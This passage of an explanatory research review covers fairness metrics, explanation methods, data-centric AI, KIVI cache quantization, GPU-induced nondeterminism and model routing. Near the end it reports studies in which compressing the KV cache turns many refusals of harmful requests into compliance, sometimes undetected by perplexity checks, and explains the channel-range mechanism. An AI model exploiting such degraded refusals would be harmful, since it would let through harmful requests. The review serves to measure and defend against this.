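They propose comparing the cumulative curves. For each possible score x, F_A(x) is the share of group A that scores x or less, and F_B(x) is the same for group B. The area between the curves is:

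ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx

Between 0.1 and 0.9, F_B is 0.5, while F_A is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. The curves are therefore 0.5 apart over a width of 0.8, and the area between them is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This area is also the average gap in acceptance rates over all possible cutoffs, and it is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution of scores.

Han and colleagues re-tested existing methods for making models fairer. The table shows their results for men and women on a US census dataset where the task is to predict whether someone has a job.

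| Training method | Accuracy | Gap in average scores | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| Penalty on the gap in averages | 81.6% | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| Adversarial | 77.7% | 0.008 | 0.010 |

In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict a person's gender from the model's score, and the model learns to make that prediction fail. This looks much fairer than the penalty when we compare the curves, although the penalty looks fairer on averages. The penalty removed 94% of the gap in averages but only about half of the area between the curves, as we would expect if the model learned to match the averages and little else.

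When one group's scores are higher throughout the range, the area equals the gap in average scores. On a similar dataset about income, both measures gave a gap of 0.016 between men and women for the model trained with the penalty. The area gives every cutoff equal weight, but a lender that will only use a cutoff of 0.8 should care more about the gap there, which is 0.5 in the example, than about the average gap of 0.4.

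### Representation neutralization

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about a person's group from a network, but it can also remove useful information. In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021), Du, Mukherjee, Guanchu Wang, Ruixiang Tang, Hu and colleagues tried leaving the group information in the network and training the final layers not to use it.

They first train a network normally and freeze its encoder, the part that turns a person's data into a list of numbers. They then retrain the final layers on the average of the encoder's outputs for two people who have the same correct answer but belong to different groups. For example, suppose the encoder represents a man as (2, 1) and a woman as (2, −1), where the first number reflects their qualifications and the second their gender. The average is (2, 0), which keeps the qualifications and cancels out the gender.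 The final layers are trained to match the average of the original network's predictions for the two people, after those predictions are made less confident.

This requires knowing each person's group, which many datasets don't record. The team therefore trained another network to exaggerate the bias and guessed the groups from its confidence. When that network was very confident, and correct, that someone would get the favorable outcome, the team put that person in the advantaged group.

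They tested the method on data about income, medical care and photos of faces. The medical task was to predict who would use a lot of care, and the groups were white and non-white patients. The team measured demographic parity as the ratio of the groups' rates of favorable predictions, so 1 is ideal. The method raised the ratio from 0.866 to 0.936 or 0.964 (the paper's tables disagree) and lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 83.9%. It also cut the gap on a measure that compares people with the same true outcome from 0.210 to 0.099.

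When the team assigned people to groups at random, that second gap still fell to 0.163, and accuracy was higher, at 85.6%. This may be partly because some random pairs contain people from different groups. As with the shuffled shortcut scores, the careful labeling accounts for only part of the improvement.

The team used explanation here only to check the repair. Using the income data, they trained a simple model to mimic the final layers and another to predict gender from the encoder's output, then compared the two models' weights. The similarity between the weights for "male" and for a high income fell from 0.272 to 0.075, which suggests that the final layers were using gender less. The encoder still contains information about gender, so a developer who reused the encoder with new final layers could bring the bias back.

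Hu's former students have continued to work on fairness. NJIT lists two 2025 journal papers on it by Du, one on making fair classifiers work on new data and one, written with Hu, surveying fairness in healthcare. In July 2025, Ninghao Liu received an NSF grant with Gengchen Mai of UT Austin to measure and reduce geographic bias in foundation models.

### Making explanations useful

It is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed in either of Du's 2021 methods. Liu's question, "is XAI really helping us?", applies to the whole field. Liu, Du and others gave an answer in *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2024), a paper led by Liu's student Xuansheng Wu. It argues that researchers too often stop once they have an explanation, when they should use it to improve a model or a decision. It describes seven ways to use explanations to improve AI systems and three ways to use LLMs to improve explanations.

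In one case study, they used attributions to predict whether an LLM had answered a question correctly. The model, Vicuna-7B, read a paragraph and answered questions that required information from several sentences. They used gradients to find the sentences that most influenced each answer. They then trained a small classifier to judge the answer from those sentences, and compared it with classifiers that saw the whole paragraph or only the sentences people had marked as relevant. They kept a fifth of the 950 examples for testing.

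| What the classifier saw with the answer | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 56.9 |
| Sentences chosen by attribution | 64.1 |
| Sentences chosen by people | 67.6 |

F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds. Random guessing scored 49.6. The attributions provided most of the benefit of human labels without the work of labeling. But a small classifier may just do better with less text, and the team didn't test sentences chosen in a simpler way, such as by counting the words they share with the question.

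A second case study does compare the attribution-based method with one that doesn't use attributions. The task was to detect when ChatGPT had made something up. Outsiders can't calculate gradients for ChatGPT, so the team took attributions from Vicuna-7B. The explanations therefore describe a different model from the one that wrote the answers. Their detector had an F1 score of 81.4, slightly below the 82.6 of FacTool, which prompts GPT-4 to check the answer. Wu and colleagues count this as a success because Vicuna is much smaller than GPT-4.

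However, neither result is good. Random guessing had a precision of 88%, so about 88% of the test answers contained something made up. A detector that flagged every answer would therefore have an F1 score of about 94, higher than either result.

Other researchers have used the paper's ideas. For example, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) uses the paper's ten strategies to argue that developers and ordinary users need different explanations. In July 2025, Liu received an NSF grant to lead a project on adaptive learning that involves teachers and explainable generative AI. If the project compares teachers' decisions with and without the explanations, it could provide a better test than these benchmarks.

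A simpler method that doesn't use explanations may work as well as those that do. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) removes a known shortcut by editing the input. Suppose an LLM guesses people's occupations from their biographies and is influenced by gender. Another model rewrites each biography with male and then female names and pronouns, and the method averages the LLM's predictions for the two versions. If the LLM gives a 73% chance that the male version describes a surgeon and a 27% chance for the female version, the average is 50%, whichever version was the original. In tests on six LLMs, the full method, which sometimes weights the versions unequally, often performed nearly as well as retraining the model on balanced data. It needs neither attributions nor access to the model's weights.

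It requires someone to know what the shortcut is. Attribution might help find it, but there are other ways. In *UNMASK* (2026), an LLM reads batches of training examples and proposes superficial patterns, each with a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. Another LLM then edits examples to help check whether a pattern affects the classifier. Attribution would be worth the trouble only if it found shortcuts that this search misses, such as patterns too subtle to write as a simple test.

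## Data quality, compression and repeatable outputs

Shortcuts often start in the training data, so one way to prevent them is to fix the data. This is the approach of data-centric AI. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Daochen Zha wrote with Hu at Rice, divides the work into three tasks. The group first proposed this division two months earlier in a shorter paper, *Data-centric AI* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023).

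The first task is to build training data, which includes labeling it. For example, someone can write a rule that labels any product review containing "refund" as negative, instead of reading every review. This is fast, but a model trained on those labels might learn little more than to look for "refund".

The second task is to build the data that people give a finished model, including test sets and prompts. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of 900 younger patients and 55% of 100 older ones. Its overall accuracy is 91%, and the poor results for older patients are visible only when someone splits the test set by age. The survey also covers algorithmic recourse, which looks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. For a rejected loan application, that might be a higher account balance.

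The third task is to maintain the data as it changes. A company might track what share of its customer records have missing or outdated values and fix those records before they affect the model.

Splitting test sets helps with fairness, and recourse helps with both fairness and explainability. Tests on deliberately altered inputs, or on data from a new place or time, measure robustness. Most work on training data aims to improve accuracy, though the survey notes that removing race and gender can reduce bias and that choosing features carelessly can increase it. Checking for missing values makes a system more reliable. The survey also counts speeding up database queries as maintenance, but this only saves time.

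### KIVI

Zirui Liu's best-known work reduces the memory an LLM needs while generating text. An LLM generates one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In each layer, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token, both of which are lists of numbers. The key helps determine how much attention the token gets, and the value holds the information it contributes. Storing these in the KV cache means the model doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. Hugging Face's *Unlocking Longer Generation with Key-Value Cache Quantization* (2024) estimates that the cache for 10,000 tokens takes up about 5 GB in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, almost a third as much memory as the model itself.

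*KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) stores most of these numbers in 2 bits instead of 16, a form of compression called quantization. Two bits allow only four levels. KIVI spaces them evenly between the smallest and largest number in a group and rounds each number to the nearest level:

level spacing = (max − min) / 3

Suppose a token's key is (1, 2, 1, 100). If all four numbers share one range, the levels are 1, 34, 67 and 100. The first three numbers all become 1, so the difference between 1 and 2 disappears.

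Liu and colleagues found that real keys often have this pattern, in which a few positions in the list, called channels, hold very large numbers for token after token. KIVI therefore gives each channel its own range, calculated over 32 tokens. If the second channel runs from 1 to 4 over those tokens, its levels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the 2 can be stored exactly. If the fourth channel runs from 94 to 100, the 100 can be stored exactly too.

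Values have no such pattern, but the grouping still matters because the model adds up the values of all the tokens, weighted by attention, and a few tokens get most of the weight. Giving each token its own range keeps an extreme number in an ignored token from distorting an important one, and rounding errors in the ignored tokens then have little effect. In Llama-2-13B, grouping values by channel made the error in the result about 14 times larger than grouping them by token.

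KIVI can't set a channel's range until it has enough tokens, so it keeps up to 128 recent tokens at full precision. The table shows how each choice affects Llama-2-13B's scores on CoQA (conversational questions) and GSM8K (grade-school math).

| How the cache is stored | CoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 66.4 | 22.7 |
| 2 bits, keys and values by token | 52.9 | 4.6 |
| 2 bits, keys and values by channel | 2.9 | 0.0 |
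| 2 bits, keys by channel, values by token | 63.5 | 12.2 |
| KIVI (as above, recent tokens at full precision) | 66.2 | 20.8 |

On math, the recent tokens account for most of the recovery from 4.6 to 20.8.

With Llama-2-7B on a single GPU, KIVI cut peak memory use, counting the model's weights, by a factor of 2.6. This let the GPU handle up to four times as many requests at once and produce text 2.35 to 3.47 times as fast. Going from 16 bits to 2 shrinks the cache by less than a factor of eight, because KIVI also stores each group's range. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) calculates that 4-bit KIVI uses about 5 bits per number. With the same overhead, 2-bit KIVI would use about 3, and the cache would shrink by a factor of about five.

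Hugging Face says KIVI "largely inspired" the compressed cache in its Transformers library, but the 2024 version grouped both keys and values by token, leaving out KIVI's main idea about keys. In Hugging Face's tests, 4 bits worked about as well as 16, but at 2 bits the score on one summarization test fell from 41.1 to 14.0. KIVI scored 42.2 on that test at 2 bits. The library still offers the feature, and Hugging Face warns in *Cache strategies* that it can slow the model down on short texts.

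In 2026, researchers still use KIVI as a baseline and as a starting point for new methods. *Read What Matters* (2026) reports a method that scores higher than 2-bit KIVI in all six of its long-text comparisons, though KIVI's cache is smaller. *KVarN* (2026) modifies KIVI to limit the errors that build up when a model reasons at length. Some newer models also have less to compress. *FlagRot* (2026) tests one that keeps a cache in only 16 of its 64 layers, and plain KIVI matches 16-bit accuracy on that model.

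### Different answers to the same prompt

Rounding also affects uncompressed models. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Hu and Zirui Liu, shows that a model's answers to the same prompt often vary, even when it always picks the most likely next token and should therefore give the same answer every time.

When a computer rounds after each step, the order of addition can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of GPU, how many are working together, and the batch size, which is how many requests they process at once.

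These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, the model gave "know" a 49.75% chance and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers used different words at that point and continued from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They compared three number formats: FP32, which uses 32 bits, and FP16 and BF16, which use 16 bits. BF16 keeps fewer digits than FP16. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points. AIME is a math competition with 30 problems, and MATH500 is a larger set of math problems.

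| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract understates the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. But each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers make a big difference. The effect on MATH500 was much smaller. The DeepSeek model writes out long reasoning, which gives small differences more chances to grow. The length of its AIME answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

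Yuan and colleagues recommend running a model several times with some randomness and reporting the average and its uncertainty. For a single run, they recommend FP32, which takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. As a compromise, they propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its MATH500 answers differed between setups, compared with more than 90% in BF16. It does all its arithmetic in 32 bits, so it probably saves much less time than memory.

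Another solution is to fix the order of addition. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) credits Yuan and colleagues with the first systematic study of the problem. It also describes a method from Thinking Machines Lab that gives the same result for any batch size but slows the main calculations by about 20%, and whose results can still differ between types of GPU. The paper's own method removes that difference too. According to *Projects*, Liu's list of his own work, he and his colleagues released a method in November 2025 that gives identical results when the number of GPUs changes.

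These methods help researchers tell whether a better score came from a new technique or from the hardware, but they don't make the answers more accurate.

### Passing on uncertain questions

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), another paper co-written by Hu and Zirui Liu, studies a small model that could run on a phone and passes a question to a larger model when low confidence suggests its own answer is likely to be wrong. The team tested eight ways to measure confidence on eight small models and 14 datasets, with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini as the larger models.

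The measure has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and always reports 60% confidence. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for deciding which questions to pass on.

Prompting the small model to state its confidence worked poorly. Perplexity, based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer, worked much better. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Probes trained to predict whether the answer was right also did well, even when the training questions came from other datasets.

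Small models could nearly match large ones on the questions where the small models were most confident. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a four-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4o mini on the 20% of questions where the smaller model was most confident.

A developer still has to choose the confidence score below which the small model passes a question to the larger one. Chuang and colleagues found that the spread of confidence scores depended mostly on the model and the confidence measure, and little on the dataset. The developer can therefore set the cutoff with existing questions before seeing any from the new task. But the small model won't pass on a question if its wrong answer has a high confidence score, and the larger model may be wrong too.

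### Whether compression affects trustworthiness

Hu's January 2026 talk covered using LLMs on long texts, such as medical articles. According to the abstract published by Hefei University of Technology, he proposed giving distant tokens only approximate positions, so a model can read texts at least eight times longer than those it was trained on. He also proposed storing the model's record of earlier tokens at 2-bit precision, which, according to the abstract, reduces memory use eightfold and gives a 3.5-fold speedup "without sacrificing performance". One application was reducing hallucination, or made-up answers, in health chatbots by having them retrieve information from long texts.

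The abstract attributes these gains to LLMs' robustness to the noise from imprecise calculations. This seems true of average scores but not of individual outputs. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's MATH500 answers differed in wording between BF16 setups, while its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point.

A more efficient model isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Efficiency is how much memory and time an answer takes, while reliability, one part of trustworthiness, is whether the model keeps giving good answers when conditions change. *KIVI* reports accuracy, memory and speed but not fairness or safety. Compression can also change fairness and safety, so people who rely on a compressed model need to know whether it has.

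*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) shows that the usual tests can miss a loss of refusals caused by compression. The team gave 11 models harmful requests and measured how many refusals turned into compliance when the cache was compressed. With a simple 4-bit method, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but its perplexity also rose sharply, so a perplexity test would have caught the problem. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.8%.

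Xu and colleagues' explanation resembles the (1, 2, 1, 100) example. In some models, the channels that matter for refusing hold small numbers, which are lost when one large channel stretches the shared range. In eight of the nine main models, compressing the keys alone caused at least 76% of the damage. Switching to KIVI restored 96.8% of the lost refusals in Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits but only 22.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. So KIVI's way of grouping keys, which Liu and colleagues chose to preserve accuracy, can also preserve safety, but not in every model.

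The evidence on compressing a model's weights is more mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) finds that compression generally makes models less fair and less safe. Nearly every method reduced safety on non-English prompts, especially Korean ones, but 8-bit models often did as well as the originals in the safety tests overall. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), which covers ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, reports a loss of less than 2% for models with more than 1.5 billion parameters.

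Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the effect. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. At 4 bits, refusals fell by 4.7 percentage points when counted by a program that looked for refusal phrases. After the team used human labels to correct for errors, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. On a test of whether a model prefers a true answer to a made-up one, compression raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 points under one scoring method and lowered it by 13.6 under another. On a test of social bias, 4-bit compression significantly changed the accuracy of only two models, raising one and lowering the other.

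Abbas and colleagues also found that a common 8-bit compression method makes a model's answers depend on which other questions are in the same batch. In the six models they checked, the number of answers that changed when the batch was rearranged was 57% to 119% of the number that changed when the model was compressed. A researcher who compares an 8-bit model with the original only once could therefore mistake an effect of batching for an effect of compression.
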